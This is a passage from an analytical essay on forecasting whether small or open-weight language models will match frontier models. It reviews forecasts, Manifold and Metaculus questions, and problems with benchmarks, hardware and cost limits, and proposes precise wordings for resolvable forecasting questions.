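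Two other forecasts concern open models of any size. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a line to open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months and much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag had shrunk from 15 months to one or two. When the date arrived, Raschka measured a lag of about three months on a related index. Dborin's flat average was closer to this than the trend line was, though somewhat too high.

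FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gives a 13% chance that an open model will rank first on a major index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027, and a 35 to 45% chance that one will reach first place at all. The median lead lasts about seven weeks, so an open model would need roughly two such leads to reach 91 days. This forecast will be easy to check. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models won't keep up in every area, which is plausible but almost impossible to disprove.

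### Questions on forecasting platforms

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the question *Is scale unnecessary for intelligence* requires a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters to score above 75% on GPQA, 80% on SWE-bench Verified and 95% on MATH, a set of competition problems. In July 2025, traders gave this a 25% chance of happening before 2027. They gave it 72% in the 2030 version of the question.

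Small models met part of the question's criteria within months. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.7% on GPQA Diamond in March 2026, according to *Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 9B Outperforms OpenAI's 120B on Graduate-Level Reasoning* (awesome-ai-radar). The software part is harder. In April, Qwen3.6-27B still scored below 80% on SWE-bench Verified, even though it has almost three times as many parameters as the question allows.

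The question also limits each answer to one minute but doesn't specify the hardware. Its author expects optimised machines to produce more than 100,000 tokens in that time. At Edge0's 80 tokens a second, a laptop would produce 4,800. A model that needs long reasoning could therefore pass on an optimised machine and fail on the laptop.

Manifold's *What year will an o3-mini level model first run on a phone?* had a similar problem. Its creator added the minimum of 2 tokens a second only after a trader asked about speed. Then the company Nexa AI said it had run gpt-oss-20b on a phone, which might have settled the question in 2025. But Nexa had rounded the model's parameters aggressively and hadn't tested the rounded version, and someone replied in the comments that it probably wouldn't count without solid benchmarks. Traders put most of their money on 2026.

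In another Manifold question, forecasters guessed on average that the smallest open model to match GPT-3.5 in 2025 would take up 1.83 gigabytes. A model could qualify by scoring 70% on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, or 35% on GPQA Diamond, only ten points above random guessing. A tiny model could perform very differently on the two tests. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's Hunyuan 4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, far above the required 35%.

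On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) resolved "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025, and the site annulled the question for 2026. Another Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, resolved "yes" before its 2027 deadline. These results don't show whether small models can keep up, since an open model can have a trillion parameters.

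### How to word the question

To be settled later, a forecasting question needs a size limit, a task, a rule about tuning, a measure and a date. The measure is the easiest to get wrong. Traders on Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* noticed that a gap of 7 points or less was almost certain once both kinds of model approached the maximum score. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, compares periods by setting the best score in each to 100. This works in hindsight, but forecasters don't know what the best score will be. Indexes also change; Artificial Analysis, for example, revised its main one twice within two years.

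A question about general ability could use Ergo's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is designed for comparisons over time:

> By 31 December 2028, will any developer publish the weights of a model that has at most 10 billion total parameters and scores 323 or more on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index? Any training method is allowed, including distillation. The index's usual test conditions apply. If Artificial Analysis retires the index, the test becomes whether the model has matched Ergo on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

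A "yes" would require a halving at least every 3.7 months, so the result would help distinguish the first row of the opening table from the others. Counting total parameters excludes large sparse models.

Pateder's forecast needs a hardware limit instead:

> On 31 December 2029, will any model that runs offline on an unmodified laptop sold new for $1,000 or less in June 2026 match Claude Fable 5's score on a private test of 500 questions? The model must produce at least 8 tokens a second on the laptop with 8,000 tokens of context, and the tester must use the rounded copy that runs there.

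Somebody has to record Fable 5's score now, because Anthropic may withdraw the model before 2029. The questions should also be hard enough that Fable 5 gets many of them wrong, or the small model could match it only because both are near the maximum score.

For a specialised model, the comparison has to give both sides similar help:

> On 31 December 2027, will an open model with at most 10 billion total parameters, fine-tuned for $500 or less, sort 2,000 new insurance claims with an accuracy no more than two percentage points below that of the best closed model on sale? Both sides may use the same 20,000 labelled claims. The closed model also receives the written rules, and if its owner offers fine-tuning, its user may spend up to $500 on it.

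The two-point margin allows for chance. If both models are about 90% accurate, a test of 2,000 claims can easily put either of them almost two points ahead by luck. The $500 limit comes from a Manifold question about matching o4-mini, where it covered computing and access to other models. The base model had to date from June 2025 or earlier, but the question's author accepted training data written by much newer models if the total stayed within the limit, so a "yes" could depend more on a later teacher model than on the small model's own design. In the insurance question, the $500 doesn't cover the labels, which could cost far more than the fine-tuning.
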